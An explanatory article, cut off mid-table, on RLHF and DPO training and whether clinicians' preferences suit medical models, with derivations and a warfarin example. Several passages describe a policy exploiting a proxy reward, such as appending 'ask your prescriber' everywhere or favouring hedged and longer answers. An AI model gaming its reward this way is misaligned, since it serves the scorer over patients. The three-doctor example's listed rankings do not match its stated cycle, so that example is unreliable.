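# Direct preference optimisation, RLHF and the use of clinicians' preferences to train medical language models

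## Training a model on preferences, and what this means in medicine

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A person reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one. Training on thousands of these judgements makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer people chose. The method became widely known through ChatGPT (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simpler alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on the same kind of judgements with a single classification loss. Developers of medical models use both methods, and some of them ask doctors, nurses or pharmacists to judge the answers. It is an open question whether clinicians' preferences are a sound basis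 for training, because the answer a doctor prefers may be wrong or may not improve a patient's health.

A patient taking warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, might ask a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe. The model could give either of two answers. The first is a warning that combining the drugs raises the risk of serious bleeding, with advice to ask whoever prescribed the warfarin. The second is that ibuprofen is fine.

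The evidence supports the warning. *Does coprescribing nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs and oral anticoagulants increase the risk of major bleeding, stroke and systemic embolism?* compared 3,177 patients on oral anticoagulants (warfarin's class) with 3,177 similar patients who also had at least one prescription for a nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug, or NSAID (ibuprofen's class). Patients prescribed both had major bleeds at 2.77 times the rate of the other group (95% confidence interval 1.84 to 4.19). This result is observational and covers whole classes of drugs. For warfarin specifically, *Comparing the Efficacy and Safety of Apixaban Versus Warfarin in Morbidly Obese Patients* cites a meta-analysis by Villa Zapata and colleagues that also supports the warning.

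### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The warning answer and the reassuring answer therefore each have their own very small probability, and training changes those probabilities.

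In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation. Xiao and Zhu (2026) apply the term to text in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, where the action is the next token and the situation is the prompt plus everything written so far. The policy is thus the language model itself, seen as a probability distribution over answers y to a prompt x, usually written π(y | x).

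Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict web text. A model that has only been pretrained is poorly suited to answering patients. Lambert shows how one large base model continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gave the right name, then went on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and other fragments typical of web pages. Given the warfarin question, such a model might continue with three more questions from the same patient forum instead of answering it.

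In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write example answers, and training raises the probability of each token in them. OpenAI's InstructGPT project set the pattern for most later work. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors for the project and fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts with written answers (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). For a medical model, clinicians could write the examples.

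Imitation has limits, though. As Lambert points out, SFT adjusts the model token by token towards a given text, whereas preference training works on whole answers and also includes answers to avoid. Good examples are also hard to write. A pharmacist writing the ideal reply about ibuprofen has to decide how much to explain about stomach bleeding, whether to suggest another painkiller, and what to advise someone who has already swallowed two tablets. Two good pharmacists would write different replies, but both would choose between the warning answer and the reassuring one in seconds. Rafailov and colleagues say the field moved to comparisons because relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. The advantage shrinks when the answers are long and differ only in a subtle error of dose, since a clinician then needs nearly as much knowledge to choose as to write.

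The basic unit of preference data is the preference pair, a prompt with two answers, one marked preferred and the other rejected. The labels show only which answer was preferred, not whether either is correct. Both may be correct or both wrong, and Lambert notes that a model can still learn from the pair.

### RLHF in three steps

The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), described above. The later steps start from the resulting model, and developers keep a frozen copy of it as the reference model.

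The second step is to train a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. It is usually built from the SFT model by replacing the final layer with one that outputs this score. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank four to nine answers for each of about 33,000 prompts, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

To get from choices to scores one needs an assumption about how people choose, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring answer y₁ to answer y₂ depends only on the gap between their scores:

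P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. If two answers have the same score, a labeller is equally likely to prefer either. If the warning answer scores 1 point more than the reassuring one, the labeller has a 73% chance of preferring it; with a gap of 2 points the chance is 88%, and with 3 it is 95%. Adding 10 to both scores leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a score has meaning only in comparison with another.

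Fitting the reward model means choosing scores that make the observed choices probable. With y_w for the preferred answer and y_l for the rejected one, the loss on each pair is

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

If the labeller chose the warning answer and the reward model scores it 1 point higher than the reassuring answer, the loss is 0.31. If the model instead scores the reassuring answer 1 point higher, the loss is 1.31, and training moves the two scores towards the labeller's order.

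To test whether reward models can predict the preferences of new labellers, Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the unseen group's choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for labellers whose data they had trained on. Both figures are close to the 72.6% rate at which the labellers agreed with each other. The Bradley-Terry model treats all such disagreement as random variation around one shared score. That seems right for lapses of attention, but it is more doubtful when a cardiologist and a family doctor consistently want different things from an answer about anticoagulants.

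The third step is reinforcement learning. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. No human labels enter at this point: for InstructGPT the team used about 31,000 prompts with nothing attached. The objective is

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(y | x) ‖ π_ref(y | x))

where E is the average over prompts and over the policy's own answers, and π_ref is the reference model. In words: raise the average score as far as possible, after deducting a charge for moving away from the reference model. That charge is the KL penalty. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which here is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over answers the policy generates, and it is zero when the two models are identical. The number beta (β) sets the price, so a small beta lets the policy move further.

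Suppose the warning answer scores 2, and training has made the policy ten times as likely as the reference model to produce it. The penalty is beta times the natural logarithm of 10, which is about 2.3. At a beta of 0.1, the penalty is 0.23 and the net reward is 1.77, so the shift is well worth making. At a beta of 1, the penalty is 2.3 and the net reward is −0.3. If other answers average around zero, further training will then make the warning answer less likely again.

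Text consists of discrete tokens, so developers cannot simply differentiate the score with respect to the policy's parameters. The usual algorithm for getting round this is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which repeats a short cycle:

1. The policy generates an answer, and the reward model scores it.
2. A further network, the value model, estimates what score was to be expected at each point in the text. The difference between the actual result and this estimate is the advantage.
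3. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one.
4. A clipping rule removes the incentive to push the ratio between a token's new and old probability outside a narrow band around 1.

Clipping limits the size of each update, while the KL penalty limits how far the model drifts from the reference model over the whole run. Xiao and Zhu count four networks in the full procedure (policy, reference, reward and value), which largely explains why people looked for lighter methods. DPO needs neither the reward model nor the value model. GRPO, a newer reinforcement learning method, drops the value model by scoring each answer against others to the same prompt.

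Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Both reasons stem from the reward being a proxy for answer quality. If the preferred answer in the training pairs nearly always ended with advice to ask the prescriber, a reward model could learn to score that phrase highly. A policy trained without the penalty would then add it to every answer, even when the question was how to open the bottle.

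InstructGPT had a similar problem. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it wrote a paragraph on why nobody could accurately predict the outcome. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because they had told labellers to reward epistemic humility, so the labellers tended to favour answers that hedged, and the reward model learned that preference. A KL penalty can slow this kind of drift but cannot correct it, because the fault is in the labels.

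Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they even preferred the version with 1.3 billion parameters to the GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, the rate of invented facts fell from 41% to 21%. But the same PPO training that made labellers prefer the model also lowered its scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension, and the team recovered most of the loss only by mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the procedure.

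### Four things a medical model could be trained towards

RLHF is now one stage of several. In Lambert's account, developers follow SFT with preference training and then with reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. An exam question with an answer key suits such checking. The warfarin question, as a patient would actually put it, has no key, and for questions like that developers still turn to people's judgement. When the people are clinicians it is tempting to describe the result as a model trained on medical expertise. But a medical model could be trained towards any of four things:

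1. the correct answer, meaning what is true about ibuprofen and warfarin;
2. the guideline, meaning what a professional body advises clinicians to do;
3. what clinicians prefer, meaning which of two answers a clinician picks;
4. what is good for the patient, meaning fewer bleeds, less pain and a decision the patient understands.

All four coincide for the warning and reassuring answers, which makes the pair a convenient example. The association with bleeding is well supported, although its size is uncertain. The increase in gastrointestinal bleeding was about threefold in the matched cohort above and nearer twofold in a Danish cohort of 51,794 anticoagulated patients. Professional advice also supports the warning. *Prevention of Gastrointestinal Bleeding in Patients Receiving Direct Oral Anticoagulants*, a review for prescribers of the newer alternatives to warfarin that also reports the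 Danish figures, treats avoiding NSAIDs as central to prevention. A clinician would be unlikely to pick the reassuring answer, and a patient who followed it could come to harm.

Small changes to the case make the four differ. A guideline is written for the typical patient and may predate newer evidence. A patient in severe pain whom nothing else has helped may do better with a few supervised days of ibuprofen than by following the general advice. If two answers describe the risk correctly but the clinician picks one because it is twice as long and uses neat bullet points, the label reflects a taste in formatting. Lambert lists verbosity and formatting habits among the known biases of preference data. A clinician may also like an answer that says little more than "ask your prescriber", because a careful professional would say that, but it gives very little help to a patient who has a headache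 on Friday night and cannot reach the prescriber before Monday.

A clinician label records which of two answers a licensed health professional preferred. Developers use it as evidence that the preferred answer is correct, follows guidelines and is good for patients. This inference is reasonable because clinicians know a good deal of pharmacology, work with guidelines and see what happens to patients. When a pharmacist prefers an answer that includes a warning, the most likely explanation is that the warning is true. The preferences of OpenAI's contractors offered no such assurance on medical questions.

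The strength of the evidence depends on what the clinicians were asked. In the InstructGPT work, contractors labelling training data were told to put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluation, Ouyang and colleagues told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because those were what the team really cared about. The training and test preferences were therefore answers to different questions. A clinician could likewise choose one reply about ibuprofen as more helpful and another as safer. Ouyang and colleagues also concede that their labellers had not written the prompts and could misjudge what the user wanted. Clinicians could misjudge what patients want for the same reason. The paper suitably limits its claim to having aligned a model to the preferences of particular people doing a paid job under particular instructions.

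In medicine, "feedback" can also include judgements that no clinician made. Vahdati, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding large language models for radiology*, explain RLHF to radiologists as training on human preferences, but their example is a system for writing chest X-ray reports that gets its preferences from another language model acting as judge. Such a system may work well, but its labels are evidence about the judge model's output. It would take further argument to show that they match what a radiologist would prefer, and more still to show that the preferred reports are accurate about the patient's chest.

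The training algorithm uses none of these distinctions. The Bradley-Terry loss contains two scores and a record of which answer somebody chose, and the RLHF objective contains the resulting reward and a penalty for drift, but neither includes patient outcomes such as bleeding. The reward model will tend to favour answers that resemble the warning answer if clinicians chose it because it was true, but if they chose it because it was longer, PPO will produce longer answers.

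## How DPO trains a model without a separate reward model

DPO replaces the last two steps of RLHF, training a reward model and reinforcement learning, with a single round of training on the preference pairs. It starts from the same KL-penalised objective, and an exact formula gives the best policy under that objective for any reward. Rafailov and colleagues based DPO on a rearranged version of this formula, which gives the reward for which a given policy would be best. Training adjusts the language model until the reward implied by its own probabilities fits the labellers' choices.

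The derivation needs only logarithms and the Bradley-Terry model. Lambert's *Lecture 6* shows every line of the algebra for readers who want smaller steps than those below.

### The best policy for a given reward

The KL penalty is beta times an average of log ratios over the policy's own answers, so it fits inside the same average as the reward. For a prompt x, the task is to

maximise E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

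Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation:

minimise E[log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) − r(x, y)/β]

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), it can move into the denominator of the log ratio:

minimise E[log(π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)))]

The denominator is now the reference model's probability of the answer, multiplied by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. Summed over all answers, these products generally do not come to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing each by their total makes them so. The total is the partition function, Z(x):

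Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

and the distribution that results is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Written with π*, the objective becomes

minimise KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x)

Z(x) depends only on the prompt, the reference model, the reward and beta, so the policy affects only the KL term. This term is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*.

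To illustrate the formula, suppose a model can give only two answers to the warfarin question. The reference model gives the warning with probability 0.2 and the reassurance with probability 0.8, and their rewards are 2 and 0. With beta at 1, the warning's probability is multiplied by e², about 7.39, and the reassurance's by 1. The products are 1.48 and 0.80, so their sum, Z(x), is 2.28 and the best policy gives the warning 65% of the time. With beta at 0.5, the warning's multiplier is e⁴ and the warning's probability under the best policy rises to 93%.

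A real model can give far more than two answers. Meta's Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*). That allows more than 10⁵¹⁰ different answers of exactly 100 tokens, and computing Z(x) exactly would require the reward of every one. Rafailov and colleagues add that even estimating Z(x) takes a lot of computation. So nobody can evaluate the formula for the best policy directly. PPO instead improves the policy gradually, using sampled answers.

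### How the partition function cancels

DPO gets round it by solving for the reward instead. Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The reward of an answer is beta times a log ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In the toy case with beta at 1, the best policy raised the probability of the warning from 0.2 to 0.649, and the log of 0.649/0.2 is 1.18. It lowered the probability of the reassurance from 0.8 to 0.351, and the log of 0.351/0.8 is −0.82. Adding the prompt term, log Z(x), which is 0.82, to each log ratio gives the original rewards of 2 and 0.

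Z(x) is still in the equation and still impossible to compute. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both answers in a preference pair respond to the same prompt. The term β log Z(x) is the same for both, so it disappears when one reward is subtracted from the other:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(β log(π*(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)) − β log(π*(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)))

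The remaining terms on the right are easy to compute. The log probability of an answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, and a language model produces all of those in one pass over the text.

Z(x) cancels because the data compare answers. If a pharmacist instead gave each answer a mark out of ten, there would be no second reward to subtract and Z(x) would remain. Rafailov and colleagues extend the derivation to rankings using the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the labeller picks the best answer, then the best of those left, and so on. Z(x) cancels at every stage, so a clinician who ranks four answers also provides usable data.

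### The DPO loss

The final step replaces the ideal policy π* with the policy in training, π, and chooses its parameters to make the observed preferences as probable as possible. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the loss is

−log σ(β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))

averaged over all the pairs. This is the loss that RLHF developers use to fit a reward model, with β log(π / π_ref) in place of the reward model's score. That quantity is the implicit reward. It is positive if training has made an answer more likely than it was under the reference model, and negative if training has made it less likely. The implicit reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one is the margin.

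DPO doesn't need reinforcement learning because its loss uses two answers already in the dataset instead of text sampled from the policy. The gradient is calculated the same way as in supervised fine-tuning, and the core of the loss takes about four lines of code.

### What the reward model became

In DPO the language model writes answers, and its probabilities, compared with the reference model's, are used to score them. Rafailov and colleagues make this point in their subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*. Their theoretical section addresses whether a score of this restricted form can express as many preferences as a separate reward model.

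DPO starts from the fact that many rewards are interchangeable. Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if the difference between them depends only on the prompt. In the toy case, scores of 2 and 0, of 12 and 10, and of 1.18 and −0.82 are all equivalent. Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences, because the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two answers' scores. They also lead to the same best policy, because adding a constant to the reward of every answer for a prompt doesn't favour any of them.

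Theorem 1 of the paper then shows that every class contains a reward of the form β log(π / π_ref), provided β is positive and the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero. A further proposition shows that each class contains exactly one, the member for which Z(x) equals 1. In the toy case, this is the pair 1.18 and −0.82. So for any pattern of preferences that a Bradley-Terry reward can describe, there is a policy that describes it too. The theorem covers every conceivable policy, though, and a particular network trained on a limited set of pairs may learn a different policy from the one RLHF would have produced.

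DPO also keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption itself, including the single hidden score behind everyone's choices. Zeng and colleagues show how a group can violate that assumption even when each member is consistent. Applied to clinicians, their example could run as follows. Three doctors rank answers A, B and C to the same question:

- a cardiologist ranks them C, A, B;
- a family doctor ranks them B, C, A;
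- a pain specialist ranks them A, B, C.

Suppose three clinicians compare answers A, B and C. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. An RLHF reward model would fit some compromise, and so would DPO, but DPO would train the compromise directly into the model that answers patients.

### A worked pair

The warning and reassuring answers can serve as an example again, this time as full texts from a real model, with the warning preferred and beta set to 0.1. The reference model assigns a log probability of −40 to the warning and −38 to the reassurance, which makes the reassurance e², or about 7.4, times as likely. The policy is identical to the reference model when training starts. Later in training, it assigns −38 to the warning and −41 to the reassurance.

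| | At the start | After some training |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability of the warning | −40 | −38 |
| Log probability of the reassurance | −38 | −41 |
| Implicit reward of the warning | 0 | 0.1 × (−38 + 40) = 0.2 |
| Implicit reward of the reassurance | 0 | 0.1 × (−41 + 38) = −0.3 |
| Margin | 0 | 0.5 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.474 |
| Gradient weight | 0.5 | 0.378 |

At the start, every pair has a margin of zero and a loss of log 2 (0.693), whichever answer the reference model favoured. By the later point, the policy is 20 times as likely to give the warning as the reassurance, and the implied chance that a labeller prefers the warning is σ(0.5), or 62%.

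The last row of the table comes from the gradient of the loss, which determines how each training step changes the policy. Writing r̂ for the implicit reward, the gradient for one pair is

−β · σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) · [∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x)]

(The appendix of the 2023 paper swaps the two answers inside σ, but the main text has them in the right order.) A training step moves against the gradient, so the part in square brackets raises the log probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected answer. Because the reference model is frozen, its terms drop out of the brackets, and it affects the step only through the weight in front.

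That weight is the logistic function of the negative margin. It is 0.5 at the start and falls to 0.378 once the margin reaches 0.5. At a margin of 3 it would be 0.05, and this pair would hardly affect the model. If training on other pairs had pushed the margin to −2, the weight would be 0.88. Pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks in the wrong order therefore get the largest weights.

Rafailov and colleagues tested a method without such a weight, called unlikelihood training, which raises the log probability of preferred answers and lowers that of rejected ones. Asked to summarise forum posts, the resulting model wrote the word "when" dozens of times in a row. A log probability has no lower limit, so training without the weight can keep reducing the probability of rejected answers until it damages the model's ability to write. In DPO, the weight shrinks as the margin grows.

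The loss measures change from the reference model, so the margin can be positive while the policy still favours the rejected answer. If the log probabilities had moved only to −39.5 for the warning and −38.5 for the reassurance, the margin would be 0.1 and the loss would have fallen to 0.644, but the policy would still be 2.7 times as likely to reassure the patient as to warn them. The loss also depends only on the difference between the two log ratios, so it can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely.

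### What beta does

The DPO loss has no separate KL penalty, but beta still keeps the policy near the reference model by scaling the margin, which is beta times the difference between the two log ratios. A margin of 0.5 requires a difference of 5 when beta is 0.1 but only 1 when beta is 0.5, so with the higher beta the policy can reach the same loss after moving much less from the reference model.

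A small beta can turn a modest majority among labellers into near certainty in the model. Say ten clinicians judge the warfarin pair and seven choose the warning. Considering this pair alone, the loss is lowest when σ(margin) is 0.7, which means a margin of about 0.85. At a beta of 0.1, the log ratios must then differ by about 8.5, which multiplies the odds of the warning against the reassurance by nearly 4,800. The reference model favoured the reassurance by 7.4 to 1, so the trained policy would favour the warning by about 650 to 1. The ideal RLHF policy would do the same at that beta, because the amplification comes from the objective the two methods share. This amplification is welcome if the three dissenters made a mistake, but if they had a different kind of patient in mind, their view has almost disappeared from the model.

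If a pair has only one label, its loss keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches a minimum. The margin stops growing when updates from other pairs counteract it or when training ends.

### How well the implicit reward judges answers

Developers can use the implicit reward to score answers that no person has labelled, so its accuracy on new pairs of answers matters. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) found it consistently less accurate than separately trained reward models at sizes from 2 to 7 billion parameters.

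Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) investigated the cause in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* An ordinary reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer. Answers with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so training on one also tends to change the scores of the others in the same direction. The implicit reward depends more on the exact tokens. Training might raise the score of "this can cause serious bleeding" without raising that of "you could bleed dangerously", and the paper shows that it can even lower the score of such a paraphrase.

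The researchers trained both kinds of scorer from six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, using the same general preference data. The implicit reward was usually less accurate on new pairs of the same kind and on pairs whose answers had been paraphrased or translated. It did as well or better on mathematics and code, which the training data did not target. The implicit reward therefore seems to be sensitive to wording, but this weakness need not carry over to every new subject. It still matters for medical models, because patients and clinicians describe the same thing in very different words.

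In another experiment, the same team tested a model's ability to judge answers separately from its ability to write them. The task was to find a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such a route is hard to find but easy to check. After training on pairs of valid and invalid routes, the model's implicit reward was higher for the valid route in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for the ordinary reward model. When the same language model was asked to produce routes, none were valid.

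Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a given margin while the total probability of correct answers rises by a factor of at most exp(margin/β). For a margin of 0.5 and a β of 0.1, that factor is 148. If the reference model answers correctly once in a billion attempts, the trained model might still do so less than once in six million. Medical questions are rarely this extreme, since a competent model already answers them correctly fairly often, but the result does mean that a high score on held-out pairs is weak evidence about the answers a DPO model will write.

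### What each method needs

DPO became popular largely because it is easier to run. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the PPO procedure as brittle because developers must coordinate four models. The table compares what PPO, GRPO and DPO require once the SFT model exists.

| | RLHF with PPO | RLHF with GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
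| Networks in memory | Policy, reference, reward and value models | Policy, reference and reward models | Policy and reference model |
| Data | Preference pairs for the reward model, then a set of prompts | The same | Preference pairs |
| Answers generated during training | New answers at every step | A group of new answers per prompt at every step | None |
| Main settings | Reward model training, beta, clipping range, value model training, learning rate | Reward model training, beta, clipping range, group size, learning rate | Beta, learning rate, number of passes over the data |

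Developers can reduce DPO's memory needs further. The reference model never changes and the answers are fixed, so developers can compute the reference model's log probabilities once, store them and remove the model from memory. Lambert puts the saving at about half of peak memory. Developers cannot do this in advance with PPO because the policy generates its answers during training.

Reinforcement learning updates are noisy without a baseline, such as a value model's estimate. Rafailov and colleagues show that the term containing the partition function Z(x) is a similar baseline, which measures how well the reference model would do on a given prompt. DPO needs no value model because it compares two answers to the same prompt, so this term cancels.

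In their 2023 paper, Rafailov and colleagues used a default beta of 0.1, 64 pairs per step and a learning rate that rose gradually to one millionth over the first 150 steps. For summarisation they raised beta to 0.5. They report almost no tuning, but Lambert recalls that after the paper came out in May, other developers needed until about the autumn to find data and settings that worked well.

Rafailov and colleagues propose sampling two answers per prompt from the SFT model, having people label which one they prefer, and using the same SFT model as the reference. Developers often want to reuse public preference pairs instead, but the answers in those pairs came from a model they do not have. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune their own model on the preferred answers and use the result as the reference, so that the answers in the pairs are at least fairly likely under it.

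DPO needs less computing and engineering than RLHF, which matters most to a small medical team without reinforcement learning specialists. Labelling costs the same, because a hospital that wants pharmacists to judge 5,000 pairs pays for the same hours under either method.

### The experiments of 2023

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Many developers tried DPO because of these early results, but they do not settle how the method compares with reinforcement learning today.

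In the cleanest test, GPT-2-large received the first few words of a film review and had to continue it in a positive tone. An existing sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so the researchers knew exactly what the labels measured. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used the classifier to rank them, which gave six pairs per opening. Across 22 training runs with different methods and settings, they measured each policy's reward and its KL divergence from the reference model. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence. It even beat a version of PPO that used the classifier itself as its reward. That version had no fitted reward model that could be wrong, so its shortfall must have come from the reinforcement learning step. On this short, simple task, DPO optimised the shared objective better than these implementations of PPO did.

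For summarisation, the team used Reddit posts and human preferences that an earlier project had collected. DPO and PPO both started from the same SFT version of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 then compared their summaries with ones that people had written. With each method at its best sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, GPT-4 chose DPO's summary over the human-written one about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. PPO's results fell sharply at higher temperatures, while DPO's fell much less. On news articles, which neither model had seen in preference training, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%.

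Because GPT-4 was the judge, the researchers checked its judgements against people's. Twenty-five volunteers, mostly Stanford computer science students, compared summaries from the two methods and preferred DPO's in 58% of 272 judgements. A simple 95% interval runs from about 52% to 64%, but the real uncertainty is greater because most pairs had two judges. GPT-4's choices depended on the wording of its instructions. It chose DPO's summaries 47% of the time when asked only which summary better covered the important points, and 54% when the instructions also asked for concision, so this one change reversed the winner. The researchers reasonably used the second wording for their main results because it matched the volunteers' judgements more closely.

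GPT-4 with the concise instructions agreed with the volunteers on 67% of the DPO comparisons, about as often as the volunteers agreed with one another (65%). That may make it an adequate substitute for a volunteer in judging summaries of forum posts.

The dialogue task used 170,000 conversations between people and an AI assistant, collected by the AI company Anthropic. Each ended with two answers, one marked as preferred by a person. The team trained Pythia-2.8B, which has 2.8 billion parameters. DPO was the only computationally practical method whose answers GPT-4 favoured over the preferred answers in the dataset. It did about as well as an approach that needs far more computation, in which the SFT model writes 128 answers and a reward model picks the best. The team had no proper comparison with PPO because they could not get a publicly available PPO model to outperform Pythia without further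 training, so they treated the best-of-128 method as a rough substitute. A badly trained PPO model is weak evidence about PPO, and Zeng and colleagues cite a later comparison on the same conversations in which PPO performed better than DPO.

In one dialogue example from the paper's appendix, the user asked what 7 plus 2 is. The DPO model answered nine, then gave a rambling explanation of an "arithmetic-prefix method" it had made up. The answer labelled as preferred in the dataset was 11. GPT-4 chose 11 and described it as direct and accurate.

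## When DPO and RLHF reach the same model

DPO and RLHF start from the same KL-penalised objective, so under ideal conditions they end with the same policy. The conditions are demanding:

1. People's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.
2. The policy network can express the best policy, and the reward network can express the hidden scores behind people's choices.
3. The preference pairs cover the answers that the trained policy may give.
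4. There are enough pairs to estimate the preferences accurately.
5. Training reaches the optimum in both methods.

The proof that DPO and RLHF reach the same model requires DPO's implicit reward to match the hidden score of every possible answer, apart from a constant for each prompt. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Importance of Online Data* that supervised training can't guarantee this. At best, the implicit reward will be accurate on average over answers like those in the data. A separate reward model has the same limitation, but RLHF treats answers missing from the data differently.

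### Preferences that no single score can describe

If people's choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, no set of scores is correct. DPO and RLHF may still reach the same model, because both fit scores to the same choices with the same loss. But the scores they fit then depend on which answers the developers compared most often.

For example, of the three doctors in the previous section, two preferred A to B, two preferred B to C, and two preferred C to A. If the dataset contains the same number of comparisons for each pair, the best-fitting scores are all equal and neither method changes the model. If it contains ten times as many comparisons of A with B as of either other pair, the best fit puts A 0.59 points above B, with C halfway between. At a beta of 0.1, both methods would multiply the odds of A against B by about 350. They would also shift the model from C towards A, even though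 two of the three doctors preferred C to A.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes variants of DPO that fit several types of preference separately or protect the group that a policy serves worst. These variants may suit medicine if clinicians' disagreements are systematic.

### When one answer always wins

Unanimous labels cause a different problem, which also affects the single-label pairs in the previous section. The DPO loss has no minimum, because the Bradley-Terry model assigns an answer a 100% chance of winning only if its score is infinitely higher than the other's. If people always choose the warning over the reassurance, the best policy under that loss never gives the reassurance. This is true at any value of beta, so beta no longer limits how far the policy can move.

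Many datasets contain only one label per pair, so a pair that would divide annotators looks the same as one they would all agree on. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) criticises DPO for relying on such labels, since human judgements vary. Similar pairs with opposite labels can limit the margin, but only if the network represents those pairs similarly.

Azar and colleagues proposed an alternative in 2023, identity preference optimisation (IPO). The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) explains that they began with a more general objective. It rewards an answer according to some non-decreasing function of q, the probability that people prefer it to another answer, and subtracts the usual KL penalty. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the function log(q / (1 − q)) gives the same optimum as DPO. It has no upper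 limit as q approaches 1. IPO uses q itself, which can't exceed 1, and its loss for each pair is

(margin − 1/2)²

The loss is now the same for a margin above 1/2 as for one equally far below it. If a share p of labellers choose the warning, the average loss is lowest at a margin of p − 1/2. The table compares this with DPO at a beta of 0.1. "Change in odds" is the factor by which training multiplies the odds of the warning against the reassurance.

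| Share choosing the warning | Best DPO margin | Change in odds | Best IPO margin | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 4,800 | 0.2 | 7 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.5 billion | 0.4 | 55 |
| 100% | No limit | No limit | 0.5 | 148 |

A smaller beta would make IPO change the odds more, so the middle rows don't show that IPO is better. But only IPO has a finite answer in the last row, whatever the beta. The survey's evidence that IPO avoids overfitting comes from a synthetic experiment with a simple choice among actions, which is very different from training a language model.

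A fitted reward model has the same fault in principle because it is trained with the same loss. With unanimous labels and unlimited training, the gap between its scores would grow forever, and no KL penalty can restrain a policy when the reward is infinite. In practice the gap stays finite because training ends, and Song and colleagues add that developers routinely clip or normalise the scores before reinforcement learning. Beta can then restrain the policy, though perhaps not enough, because a score gap of 5 at a beta of 0.1 still multiplies the odds of the preferred response by e⁵⁰. RLHF developers can inspect and limit the scores before they affect the policy, whereas in DPO the scores and the policy change together.

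### Answers that nobody compared

Suppose a model can give three answers, A, B and C, with reference probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Labellers compare only A and B, and 75% of them prefer A. With beta at 1, the DPO loss is lowest when the policy is three times as likely to give A as B. Many policies meet that requirement, including these two:

| | A | B | C | DPO loss | KL from the reference |
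|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.693 | 0 |
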